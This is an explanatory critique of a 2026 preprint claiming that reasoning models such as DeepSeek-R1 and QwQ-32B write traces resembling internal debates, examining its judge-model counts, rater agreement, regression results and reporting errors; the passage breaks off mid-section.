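# Internal debate and accuracy in reasoning models: the evidence of the 2026 "societies of thought" paper

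## What did the paper claim, and what must a reader know to judge it?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long stretch of working before it answers. These models solve difficult problems in mathematics and science more often than models without that training, and researchers have offered several explanations. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) added a new one in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*. They claim that a reasoning model's working reads like a discussion among people who disagree, and that the discussion helps the model reach the right answer. They call such text a "society of thought". A single model writes the whole discussion, and no prompt tells it to play several characters.

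The paper illustrates the idea with an organic chemistry question that describes a four-step synthesis and asks how many chemically distinct hydrogen atoms the final product has. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, interrupts its own working with "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene", and elsewhere raises a possibility, then dismisses it as unlikely. DeepSeek-V3, the same company's non-reasoning model, goes through the reactions in one voice, corrects nothing, and wrongly concludes that "8 is a reasonable estimate". The rest of the paper tries to establish how common this contrast is and whether the interruptions make the difference between a right answer and a wrong one, neither of which a single problem chosen for illustration can show.

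### How a reasoning model comes about

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Developers first train the network to predict the next token across an enormous body of writing. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers usually address this with instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good replies. DeepSeek-V3 is an instruction-tuned model.

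By 2022, researchers had noticed that such models solve more problems when the prompt asks them to write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought or reasoning trace. The steps help because the network does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing more tokens gives it more computation. Each new token also depends on all the text so far, so the model can use partial results it has already written down.

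Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the kind of text that led to right answers more probable. The reward usually depends on whether the answer is correct and whether the working and the answer sit between the proper markers, not on how the working reads. If dialogue still appears in the working, it is reasonable to infer that training selected it because it was useful, but this is not certain, because reinforcement learning also strengthens habits that merely accompany success.

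The instruction-tuned models in the study also wrote traces. Kim and colleagues therefore compare two kinds of trace and ask what the reasoning models' traces contain that the others lack.

### Longer computation, or a different kind of text?

The most obvious difference is that reasoning models write much more before they answer. The standard explanation of their accuracy is that they use more computation on each problem, which engineers call test-time compute. Kim and colleagues claim that better reasoning emerges "not from extended computation alone", which leaves room for computation to matter. They cite earlier studies in which extra length by itself did not account for the improvement, and which drew attention to the habits of checking a result, abandoning a failed approach and trying an alternative. Other researchers had connected these habits with words like "wait" and "however".

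Kim and colleagues add that the habits take the form of a conversation. A trace contains questions and answers, shifts in point of view, and conflicts between views that are sometimes reconciled. They argue that this structure raises accuracy both directly and by prompting the checking and backtracking that earlier work had already linked to success.

A reader has to rule out two other explanations before accepting this claim. First, a raw count of questions and objections could simply measure length, since longer texts contain more of nearly everything. Second, a solver who checks an answer and finds a mistake is likely to write something like "no, that can't be right", whether or not it makes sense to speak of a second party to the conversation. The authors address the first problem with a length control, a statistical adjustment for the number of words in each trace. The second is harder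 to resolve because it concerns how arguing and checking are defined, which a length control doesn't address.

The paper's claim is also stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. According to the abstract, the conversational features "together account for the accuracy advantage". According to the discussion, they explain "a substantial portion" of it, and the social structure of the traces "might not be epiphenomenal", meaning it might be more than a by-product. It makes sense to judge the evidence against the weaker claims first.

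### Where the idea comes from

Kim and colleagues already had a theory of reasoning when they examined the traces. As the title suggests, it draws on *Society of Mind*, a 1980s book in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky described intelligence as emerging from the interaction of many simple agents. It also draws on Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argue in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017) that human reasoning evolved as a social process in which people test claims by arguing with others who see things differently. Kim and colleagues add the older idea, which they trace to Mikhail Bakhtin, Charles Cooley and George Herbert Mead, that private thinking is itself an internalised conversation.

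Kim and colleagues also cite experimental work on human groups. Groups often outperform individuals on reasoning tasks, and varied expertise and personalities can help, especially when members really disagree rather than play devil's advocate. In AI, several research teams have had separate language models, or copies of one model, debate a problem, and have reported gains in accuracy. Kim and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have produced something similar inside a single reasoning trace, because checking different views against each other catches errors that a single line of thought would leave uncorrected.

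All this makes the hypothesis worth testing, but it isn't evidence about language models. Whether the comparison with human groups holds is also a separate question from whether dialogue-like text improves accuracy. The authors leave open whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one simulated mind imagining such a discussion.

### The models and the problems

The study compares six models whose weights anyone can download. The usual measure of a model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network.

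| Model | Kind | Parameters | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | reasoning | 671 billion | DeepSeek-V3-Base |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | instruction-tuned | 671 billion | DeepSeek-V3-Base |
| QwQ-32B | reasoning | 32 billion | Qwen-2.5-32B |
| Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct | instruction-tuned | 32 billion | Qwen-2.5-32B |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | instruction-tuned | 70 billion | no reasoning counterpart in the study |
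| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | instruction-tuned | 8 billion | no reasoning counterpart in the study |

The first four rows form two matched pairs. Most of the comparisons are between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, or between two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, QwQ-32B and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. The two Llama models, from Meta, show whether size alone makes a model produce dialogue.

The pairs matter because models differ in many ways at once. In a comparison of DeepSeek-R1 with only the smallest Llama model, any difference in the traces might have come from the size of the network, its design or the text it first learned from. Two models built from the same base model share all three and differ only in what their developers did afterwards.

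The models in each pair still differ in the data, methods and amount of their later training, and reinforcement learning that rewards right answers is only one of these differences. DeepSeek's 2025 description of R1's training says that it began with supervised fine-tuning (training to reproduce given examples) on thousands of long worked solutions, before the main reinforcement learning started. R1 may therefore have picked up some of its style by imitating those examples. If R1 debates itself more than V3 does, the comparison shows that the cause is somewhere in the later training, but not which part. Kim and colleagues write in their discussion that social reasoning emerges "autonomously" through reinforcement learning. The matched pairs can't support that claim, so it depends on their own training experiments.

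The paper analyses traces from a small sample of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, both released in 2025, although it opens by discussing reasoning models in general and mentions OpenAI's o-series by name.

The problems number 8,262, which the authors sampled from six benchmarks, or standard test sets:

- BigBench Hard collects tasks in multi-step logic and in keeping track of references, some of them as simple as evaluating a true-or-false expression.
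- GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.
- MATH (Hard) takes in algebra, geometry, probability and number theory.
- MMLU-Pro tests advanced knowledge across many subjects.
- MUSR sets reasoning problems in the form of stories, such as murder mysteries.
- IFEval checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions about its output.

The paper's methods section gives the wrong full names for two of these tests. It presents GPQA as a physics test, although the questions also cover biology and chemistry, and MUSR as a test of mathematics and symbolic reasoning, although the letters stand for "multistep soft reasoning". These errors do not affect the results, but a reader who relied on them would misunderstand the models' tasks.

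Every model received the same problems, without worked examples and at the same setting for randomness. The paper can therefore compare traces problem by problem, and the difficulty or topic of a question cannot by itself explain a difference between models. The breadth of the suite suits a claim about reasoning in general, but an overall average combines very different tasks, some of which require hardly any reasoning.

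### Four kinds of evidence

The authors first use a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count signs of dialogue in each trace. They then test whether the reasoning models show more of these signs than the models they are paired with, at similar trace lengths. This comparison can show that the traces differ, but not whether the difference helps.

The paper next uses mediation analysis, a statistical technique that divides the reasoning models' lead in accuracy into parts that pass through the measured behaviours and a part that does not. The division depends on assumptions about what causes what, and in this step the researchers did not change the amount of dialogue in a trace to see what would happen.

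For the steering experiment, the researchers used DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a much smaller model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. They found a feature in it (a direction in the network's internal activity) that responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". They then strengthened or weakened that feature while the model solved Countdown puzzles, which require combining given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target.

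The training experiments examined how the habit of dialogue forms. Kim and colleagues rewarded base models of about three billion parameters for right answers on Countdown, but not for dialogue, and checked whether dialogue increased anyway. They also first trained some models on written dialogues and others on monologues about the same problems, then compared how quickly each group improved during the reward training. Another test used true and fabricated political headlines.

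Two of the paper's four parts, the comparison and the mediation analysis, are observational and cover large models on thousands of varied problems. The other two, steering and training, are experiments on models a small fraction of R1's size, mostly using one arithmetic puzzle. Concluding that internal debate makes DeepSeek-R1 itself more accurate on graduate-level science requires combining the observational and experimental results, because no single experiment in the paper tests that claim.

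### Authors and publication

All the authors except Shiyang Lai, who works at the University of Chicago, declare employment by Google. Junsol Kim did the work as a student researcher at Google while also at the University of Chicago. Nino Scherrer is at Google, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas is at Google and the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems. James Evans, the corresponding author, is at Google, the Santa Fe Institute and the University of Chicago. The Google members belong to a team called Paradigms of Intelligence. None of the six models compared is a Google product, but the main judge is.

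Kim and colleagues posted the paper on 15 January 2026 to arXiv, a server for preprints (papers that authors release without waiting for peer review). The arXiv record lists only that version. Evans presented the work on 10 March at the opening of a Montreal research consortium's workshop, according to IVADO's *Social Reasoning and the Ecology of Thought* (2026).

The website of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), held in Seoul in July 2026, also has an entry for *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, with the same abstract as the preprint. The entry does not give a track, but the paper was probably a workshop contribution. Google Research's list of the company's accepted papers, *Google at ICML 2026* (2026), includes one co-authored by Lai and Evans and another co-authored by Scherrer, but not this one. The ICML entry's web address also lacks the element that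 marks main-conference posters in Hugging Face's *ICML 2026* (2026), a community-made index. Neither clue is conclusive. If this was a workshop paper, its inclusion at ICML is weaker evidence of scrutiny than a main-conference acceptance would be, since workshops generally review more lightly.

Google's publications site has a different abstract under the same title, listing three of the five authors. In that version of *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Evans and Lai (2026) attribute "over 60% of the accuracy advantage" to conversational behaviours and socio-emotional roles. The preprint's abstract gives no percentage, and the caption to its mediation chart gives the share as more than 20%. The Google abstract also reports that training a model on dialogues first speeds up its later learning even when the dialogues reach wrong solutions, whereas the preprint describes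 training only on dialogues that end correctly. The Google abstract mentions DeepSeek-R1 but not QwQ-32B, so it may well come from an earlier draft. The 60% figure should not be quoted as a finding of the preprint.

The preprint includes statements on contributions and competing interests but none on the availability of code or data. Its supplement gives the judge's prompts and the training settings. With these and the downloadable models, another team could rebuild much of the study, but it would have to generate and score the traces again.

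## How can debate be measured in text written by one model?

Kim and colleagues used the judging model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count events in each trace, such as questions, objections and changes of approach. In a separate task, the model judged how many voices each trace contained and described each one.

### Counting events in a trace

For the first job, a program pasted a whole trace into a prompt, and the judge replied with a whole number for each kind of event, or 0 if it found none. One prompt covers the four conversational behaviours:

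- Question-answering: the trace poses a question and later answers it. The sample phrases include "Why...? Because..." and "Let's try X...? This gives us Y".
- Perspective shift: the trace moves to a different idea, viewpoint, assumption or approach. The prompt has no sample phrases for this one.
- Conflict of perspectives: the trace disagrees with another perspective, corrects it or is in tension with it, as in "Wait, that can't be right..." or "No, actually...".
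- Reconciliation: the trace brings conflicting views together, as in "So perhaps both are true if...".

To compare models, the authors usually converted each count to a yes or no, with yes meaning that the behaviour occurred more than once in the trace.

With a second prompt, the judge counted each of twelve socio-emotional roles. The roles come from a scheme that the sociologist Robert Bales published in 1950 for recording what people do in small-group discussions.

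| Group | Roles | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | asks for orientation, opinion or suggestion | requests for information, for an evaluation or for a way forward |
| Giving | gives orientation, opinion or suggestion | facts and clarifications, evaluations and analysis, proposals such as "let us..." |
| Positive | shows solidarity, shows tension release, agrees | help or praise, jokes or satisfaction, acceptance |
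| Negative | disagrees, shows tension, shows antagonism | rejection, uncertainty or requests for help, attacks on another's status |

Bales designed his scheme for people talking in a room, and some of it fits a single model's text poorly. Expressing uncertainty counts as showing tension, so every admission of doubt adds to a trace's negative total. In one annotated trace, DeepSeek-R1 is rewriting the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire". The judge scored the draft "I hurled my hatred into the fiery blaze" as antagonism, although the hostility comes from the sentence being rewritten and not from any participant in the supposed discussion attacking another.

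The paper also measures whether roles occur in pairs. Its Jaccard index is the number of traces that contain both sides of a pair (asking and giving, or positive and negative) divided by the number that contain at least one side. If a model's traces give information but never ask for it, the index for asking and giving is 0.

The last four counts measure cognitive behaviours, using a prompt from 2025 work by Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues. Verification means checking the current result against the target. Backtracking means abandoning a path and returning to try another. Subgoal setting means dividing the problem into intermediate goals, and backward chaining means starting from the target and working back. Most of the prompt's sample phrases are about reaching a given number, such as "Since 25 is not equal to 22". This suits Countdown, but a chemistry question has no target to compare with,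 and a judge that follows the wording closely may miss other kinds of checks.

### Counting and describing voices

For the second job, the judge first decided how many perspectives a trace contained, with a perspective defined in the prompt as "a distinct cognitive perspective or reasoning role within the text". It then completed the BFI-10, a ten-item personality questionnaire, as each perspective in turn. The BFI-10 has two statements for each of the "Big Five" traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness), and the judge rated each statement on a five-point scale. A trait score is the average of the two ratings, after reversing the rating for any statement worded the opposite way.

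The judge also wrote a short description of each voice's expertise. Finally, it divided the trace into turns, listing the first ten words of each turn and the number of the voice speaking.

Personality diversity is the standard deviation of the voices' scores on one trait. For N voices with scores v₁ to v_N and average v̄, it is √[(1/N) Σ(vᵢ − v̄)²]. It is 0 when all voices have the same score, and the authors also set it to 0 when there is only one voice.

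The descriptions of expertise are text, so to measure their diversity the authors first use a Google model, EmbeddingGemma, to convert each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. Descriptions with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. The authors average the embeddings to find a centre, then take the mean cosine distance of the embeddings from it. Cosine distance is 0 for two lists that point the same way and grows with the angle between them. The paper's text calls the measure a mean, but the printed formula takes the square root of that mean. Both versions rank traces in the same order, but the size of a difference between two models would change, so anyone repeating the study would need to know which version the authors used.

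### The chemistry trace, scored

The supplement shows the result for DeepSeek-R1's attempt at the four-step synthesis problem. The judge found five voices and gave them these scores, from 1 to 5, for extraversion (E), agreeableness (A), conscientiousness (C), neuroticism (N) and openness (O):

| Voice | Role in the trace | E | A | C | N | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner/Executor | breaks the problem into steps | 2.5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
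| Associative Expert | recalls similar reactions | 1.5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Visualizer/Builder | tries to construct and name the molecules | 1.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Critical Verifier | questions assumptions and looks for errors | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Pragmatist/Strategist | considers the answer options and decides | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3.5 |

From these scores the formula gives a diversity of 1.10 for agreeableness and 1.47 for neuroticism. The first would fall to 0.50 without the Critical Verifier, and the second would fall to 0.50 without the Visualizer/Builder, which struggles with the complicated structures. The diversity on each trait in this trace therefore depends mostly on one voice, and the judge's description of that voice's task largely explains its score. The two agreeableness statements are about being trusting and about finding fault with others, so a passage that looks for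 errors will rate as less agreeable on both, regardless of personality. Likewise, a passage that expresses doubt will score high on getting nervous.

All eight passages that open with "But" were assigned to the Critical Verifier. One of them reads, in full, "But with two equivalents, likely two additions", and the judge scored it as a perspective shift and a conflict of perspectives. The sentence draws an inference from the quantities in the question, and it is hard to see who is disagreeing with whom. The Critical Verifier has more than a dozen passages in the printed excerpt, yet the judge recorded only one instance of verification in the whole excerpt, which supports the worry about a prompt written for number puzzles.

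Near-identical sentences also received different scores. Kim and colleagues use R1's "not benzene" interruption to illustrate roles such as disagreement. But in the supplement, the passage containing it scores 0 for disagreement, while a later passage that makes the same point scores 1.

The supplement lists only one voice for DeepSeek-V3's trace on the same problem. The profile describes the voice's expertise as "creative writing and linguistic analysis" and its function as taking a sentence apart and rephrasing it. V3's voice in the sentence-rewriting task has the same description, word for word. The trait scores differ between the two profiles, so the authors probably copied the wrong description into the table. This mistake wouldn't affect the diversity measures, which are 0 for a trace with one voice.

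A second error in the examples affects the division into turns. Late in the rewriting trace, R1 proposes a version whose first ten words match those of an earlier proposal. The supplement repeats the eleven passages from the earlier proposal onwards, as part of one long turn, and scores them again. A program probably searched for the ten words and stopped at the first match. The main counts come from whole traces, so this error should not affect them.

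### How well do other raters agree with the judge?

Kim and colleagues compared the judge's counts with those of one human rater and a second language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on 30 traces from the general benchmarks and 50 from training a small model on Countdown. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two raters' counts rise and fall together exactly and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

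| Behaviour or group of roles | With GPT-5.2 | With the human rater |
|---|---|---|
| Question-answering | .856 | .634 |
| Perspective shift | .849 | .737 |
| Conflict of perspectives | .912 | .864 |
| Reconciliation | .804 | .664 |
| Asking | .939 | .836 |
| Giving | .864 | .666 |
| Positive | .939 | .870 |
| Negative | .838 | .779 |
| Verification | .995 | .981 |
| Backtracking | .829 | .921 |
| Subgoal setting | .810 | .559 |
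| Backward chaining | .756 | .578 |

The agreement figures are respectable, and the figure for conflict, the behaviour closest to debate, is among the better ones. Except on backtracking, the two language models agree with each other more than the judge agrees with the person. The models may interpret text in similar ways that people don't, so the human column is the better guide to whether the counts measure the behaviours they are named after.

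The paper measures agreement between raters with ICC(3,1), which in its standard form ignores a constant gap between them, so a judge that always counted two more conflicts than the human would still score 1. Such a gap would affect most of the model comparisons, because they depend on whether a behaviour occurred more than once. A gap is also plausible. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how models evaluate their sources, the judge found that a model deferred to a source in 79 of 100 traces, while the human annotator found this in only 54.

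With a single rater, nobody can also tell how far two people would have agreed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests models on planning experiments, also began with one rater, an author who annotated 30 traces, but treated this as an initial assessment. Two researchers with chemistry expertise then annotated 60 traces, so that agreement between person and model could be compared with agreement between the two people. For *BiasTrace* (2026), two annotators labelled 100 traces, and the researchers discarded two labels on which agreement was too low.

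Agreement also seems to depend on how fine a distinction the judge has to make. These studies mostly report Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the table. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), the judge only had to decide whether a trace mainly tried to solve a problem or concluded that it was unsolvable, and kappa reached .94, about the same as between two people. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a kappa of .712 on whether a trace contains any backtracking. According to the paper, counting backtracks is even more subjective, because a run of four suggested approaches could count as four backtracks, one or none.

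*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports a more favourable result, with model judges matching human annotators 83% of the time on backtracking and 85% on checking from several perspectives. The raters chose which of two outputs showed more of the behaviour, which is easier than counting instances of it.

The chemistry trace suggests that the counts depend on how the judge receives the text. The scores of the printed passages add up to more than 30 conflicts, but when the judge read whole traces on questions from the same benchmark, it found an average of about six. The more likely explanation is that the judge counts more finely when it sees a short passage alone, though this trace may be unusually full of objections. Comparisons between models can still be valid if the judge treats every trace alike, but the absolute numbers are much less meaningful.

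### A test on real debates

To test the search for voices on text with a known number of speakers, Kim and colleagues took 1,196 conversations from the Intelligence Squared debates, removed the speakers' names and ran each conversation together into one block. The judge's estimates had a rank correlation with the true numbers of .86 for speakers and .89 for turns. Correlations this high mean that the judge put the conversations in roughly the right order, such as from few speakers to many, but they don't show how often it got the number right.

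The researchers then matched each of the judge's voices to one real speaker, choosing the pairing that gave the most agreement. The judge had assigned 82% of the text to the right person when there were two speakers, 76% when there were three and 69% when there were four. R1's chemistry trace has five voices and its rewriting trace has seven, but the paper doesn't state an accuracy for more than four speakers. The expertise measure did less well, correlating at .55 with the diversity of the debaters' actual biographies.

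This is evidence that the judge can tell people apart. Debaters presumably say "but" and "however" often. If the judge had added a new speaker each time, the extra speakers would have matched no actual debater, and the attribution scores would have been lower.

The test is still narrower than its size suggests. *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) describes the collection as 108 debates of about 12,800 words each, between two teams of two or three experts, with a moderator. A conversation between two people must therefore be an excerpt, and many of the 1,196 conversations presumably share a debate and speakers. The prompt for dividing up a trace also mentions "moderator interjections" and "short time warnings", which occur in staged debates but hardly ever in a model's reasoning. It seems to have been written with the debates in mind, so it may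 perform better on them than on the traces.

The researchers also compared the judge's findings with activity inside Llama-3.1-8B. They fed it traces from four of the models and counted how many personality-related and expertise-related features became active. R1's traces activated the most. However, one of the two measures counts the different features that become active anywhere in a trace, and a longer trace has more chances to activate each one. The paper describes a length adjustment for its steering experiment but not for this comparison.

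### When checking one's work counts as a second voice

All the validation conversations had at least two speakers, so they can't show how often the judge finds several voices in one author's work. This is a serious omission because of how the prompt defines a new perspective. The signs include "wait", "but", "actually" and "let me check", as well as corrections and shifts between roles such as calculation and verification. The judge has instructions to apply the definition by "treating each identifiable shift as a boundary between perspectives". Under this definition, someone who works out a sum alone, checks it and finds a mistake would count as more than one perspective.

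The counts of events have the same problem. In a trace from the training experiment, a small model tries four sums in a row and writes after each that the result is not 14. The judge scored the passage as four question-answers, four perspective shifts, four conflicts of perspectives and four verifications, although it contains no question. Each failed sum was counted four times, three times as conversation and once as verification. Any later finding that conversation and verification occur together has to allow for the same sentences being counted as both.

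The judge's results on its two tasks can contradict each other. In DeepSeek-V3's rewriting trace, it found only one voice but also two perspective shifts and a conflict of perspectives, apparently the remark that "burning fire" is redundant.

Earlier studies had already noted that reasoning models check and revise their work. If the judge counts these habits as conflict and as new voices, then the finding that reasoning models show more of both follows largely from the definitions. It would be true but add little. A possible reply is that a society of thought is defined by how the text behaves, and text that objects to itself and replies does behave like a discussion. That definition is reasonable, but under it the counts measure self-correction in conversational form and don't show whether several distinct points of view are present.

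Other researchers have divided traces similarly without calling the parts voices in a debate. In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) had a language model label each paragraph of a trace with one of eight roles, including Planner, Solver and Verifier. They took the roles from Alan Schoenfeld's 1985 account of the stages of problem-solving, such as understanding the problem, planning, carrying out the plan and checking the result. R1's five chemistry voices fit that list fairly well.

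Herrmann and colleagues also looked for the roles in the models' internal activity and found only a weak match. In two of four models, guessing the most common labels first worked better than predicting labels from the activity. The internal directions for Solver and Verifier were nearly parallel, which would be surprising if separate characters did the calculating and the checking. No human checked their labels either, and the authors warn that the roles don't imply separate voices.

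The counts also don't distinguish a correction that repairs an error from one that only sounds like a correction. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) classified the checking that QwQ-32B did on moral questions. Of the traces with any checking, 94.8% contained only a shallow kind of reconsideration and 1.2% contained self-correction. Moral questions rarely have a clear error to find, so the proportions may be quite different in mathematics. A judge may also struggle to tell real corrections from apparent ones. *Reasoning Jury* (2026), from Amazon AGI, reports that even leading models do poorly when they work alone to find defects in long traces.

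A direct test would be easy to run. The researchers could give the judge texts in which one person changes course and catches mistakes, such as transcripts of students thinking aloud over a problem, and check how many voices it reports. The supplement offers some evidence that the judge doesn't always find several voices, since it assigned a single voice to each of V3's traces and to an early trace from the training experiment. But those traces contain little or no self-correction, which is the feature in question. The debate collection would have provided better material. As Zhang and colleagues explain, every debater begins with a statement of up to seven minutes, in which one person speaks alone and has good reason to raise objections and answer them.

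## Do reasoning models debate themselves more than non-reasoning models?

Reasoning models debate themselves more on most of the measures. Even after adjusting for trace length, Kim and colleagues found more question-answering, changes of viewpoint and reconciliation in the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B than in those of their instruction-tuned counterparts. The results are mixed for conflict between perspectives, the closest measure to ordinary debate. At a similar trace length, QwQ-32B shows far more conflict than its counterpart, but DeepSeek-R1 does not.

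### What the regression compares

The authors used regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with several factors at once. They fitted the same equation to each behaviour in turn:

Yᵢⱼ = Σₘ βₘ Modelₘ,ᵢⱼ + γ log(Lenᵢⱼ) + α + μᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here i stands for a problem and j for one of the traces written in answer to it. Yᵢⱼ is 1 if the trace shows the behaviour more than once, and 0 otherwise. The terms on the right divide up the reasons why it might be 1:

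- Modelₘ,ᵢⱼ is 1 if model m wrote the trace. Its coefficient βₘ is the gap between that model and a reference model, which is DeepSeek-V3 for one pair and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct for the other.
- log(Lenᵢⱼ) is the logarithm of the number of words in the trace. This term removes the part of the gap that longer text would produce anyway. The logarithm treats every doubling alike, whether from 100 words to 200 or from 1,000 to 2,000, and keeps a few enormous traces from dominating.
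- μᵢ is a fixed effect, a separate constant for each problem. It absorbs whatever makes that problem prone to the behaviour in all models, such as its difficulty, topic or wording.
- α is an overall constant, and εᵢⱼ is whatever remains unexplained.

Because Y is either 0 or 1, its average is a proportion, and each β can be read as a difference in percentage points. A coefficient of .345 means that an R1 trace is 34.5 percentage points more likely than a V3 trace to show the behaviour repeatedly, given the same problem and trace length.

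All six models attempted every problem, producing 49,572 traces, so the problem fixed effects (μᵢ) can't change the raw gap between two models. They matter for the length term because hard problems tend to produce longer traces and more objections. Without μᵢ, the length coefficient would include some of the effect of difficulty.

### The adjusted differences

The supplement gives these coefficients for the two matched pairs:

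| Behaviour, role or index | DeepSeek-R1 compared with DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B compared with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Question-answering | .345 | .459 |
| Perspective shift | .213 | .378 |
| Conflict of perspectives | .012 (not significant) | .293 |
| Reconciliation | .191 | .344 |
| Asking | .189 | .200 |
| Giving | −.009 | −.008 |
| Negative roles | .162 | .450 |
| Positive roles | .278 | .312 |
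| Asking and giving together, as printed | .222 | .284 |
| Positive and negative together, as printed | .189 | .200 |

The differences are large except for giving roles and, in R1's case, conflict. QwQ-32B's traces are 46 percentage points more likely than those of its non-reasoning partner to contain repeated question-answering, and 45 points more likely to contain repeated negative roles, which cover disagreement and expressions of doubt. The gap is wider for the QwQ-32B pair than for the R1 pair on every conversational behaviour.

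Reasoning models give about four times as much information and opinion as non-reasoning models, even though the coefficients for giving are slightly negative. The coefficients use a yes-or-no outcome, which cannot show the increase because nearly every trace by every model gives information more than once.

The labels on the last two rows are probably swapped. These rows report the Jaccard index, which is high when both roles in a pair occur in the same trace. If giving occurs in almost every trace, almost every trace that contains asking also contains giving, so the index for that pair should nearly equal the figure for asking alone. Instead, the row for positive and negative roles closely matches that figure. Its R1 entry has the same value, confidence interval and test statistic as the entry for asking, and its QwQ-32B entry is almost identical. The paper's main text labels the indices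 the same way. Both indices would still be higher in the reasoning models if the labels were corrected, so the error affects only the sizes reported for each pair.

### The result missing from the main text

The main text reports significantly more question-answering, perspective shifts and reconciliation in DeepSeek-R1 than in V3. It lists all four behaviours, including conflict, for QwQ-32B, but does not discuss R1's figure for conflict. The supplement puts the difference in conflict between R1 and V3 at 1.2 percentage points (p = .127). If the two models were equally prone to conflict, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 13% of the time.

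The null result is informative because the 95% confidence interval is narrow, from −0.3 to 2.7 points. If the regression describes the data fairly, R1 shows at most about three points more repeated conflict than V3, whereas QwQ-32B shows 29 points more than its partner.

The omission matters because the paper's discussion describes reasoning models as "generating and resolving conflicts" and says such patterns "rarely occur in non-reasoning models", even when length is taken into account. For conflict, the second claim is true of one of the two model pairs. The chemistry example, in which R1 objects to its own working and V3 never does, comes from the other pair, where the overall difference in conflict disappears.

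### What the raw counts show

The supplement also gives the average number of times each behaviour occurs per trace, unadjusted for trace length. The rows for roles below are sums of the averages for Bales's individual categories.

| Average count per trace | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
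| Question-answering | 6.74 | 6.68 | 3.07 | 2.35 | 2.22 | 3.16 |
| Perspective shift | 3.47 | 5.41 | 1.09 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 1.84 |
| Conflict | 3.19 | 5.27 | 1.50 | 0.97 | 1.08 | 2.25 |
| Reconciliation | 1.97 | 2.52 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Asking | 3.35 | 3.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Giving | 57.96 | 60.94 | 14.64 | 12.26 | 12.44 | 16.17 |
| Negative roles | 6.38 | 12.74 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 1.54 |
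| Positive roles | 4.09 | 3.86 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

Both reasoning models exceed all four instruction-tuned models in every row. Size makes little difference among the instruction-tuned models, although V3 has more than eighty times as many parameters as the smaller Llama. QwQ-32B has more than three times as many conflicts as V3, with less than a twentieth of the parameters. This is good evidence against the idea that models develop dialogue just by getting larger, though the study tested only one instruction-tuned model at each size, and these models come from three companies.

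The smaller Llama even has the highest averages of the four on the first three behaviours, but a few strange traces probably inflate them. Its standard deviations on those behaviours are 17 to 18, against averages of about 2 to 3. The clearest example is the count of jokes, laughter and satisfaction, which has an average of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 3.50. That is possible only if at least one trace scored more than 180. A likely explanation is that the model fell into a loop and repeated the same sentence until it ran out of space. The regression guards against this by using a yes-or-no outcome, so a trace with hundreds of conflicts counts no more than a trace with two.

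The reasoning models differ most from the others in how often they ask for information, opinions or suggestions. They do so about three times per trace, and the others almost never do. Yet the judge counts about three instances of question-answering per trace for V3. A text can hardly pose and answer three questions without asking anything, so the judge must be counting something else as question-answering. The scoring of failed Countdown sums also showed that the judge doesn't require a question. Asking is therefore the better measure of whether a model questions itself, and it favours the paper's claim.

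The negative roles contain more uncertainty than disagreement. Expressions of tension, which include any admission of uncertainty (such as "hmm, I'm not sure"), make up roughly two-thirds of R1's raw excess over V3 and about three-quarters of QwQ-32B's over its partner. Disagreement accounts for nearly all the rest, and antagonism is close to zero in every model.

Two of R1's averages are also hard to reconcile with another table in the supplement, which lists behaviours for the hardest and easiest tasks. Weighted by the number of problems, the listed tasks average about four instances of question-answering per trace. For the overall average to reach 6.74, the unlisted medium-difficulty tasks would have to average around ten, more than any listed task. For perspective shifts, the listed tasks average too high to fit the overall figure easily. The figures for conflict and reconciliation are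 consistent between the tables, so the mismatch doesn't resolve the puzzle about R1's conflicts.

### How R1 can have twice the conflicts and no excess

R1 averages 3.19 conflicts per trace and V3 averages 1.50, but the regression finds almost no difference. The two results answer different questions.

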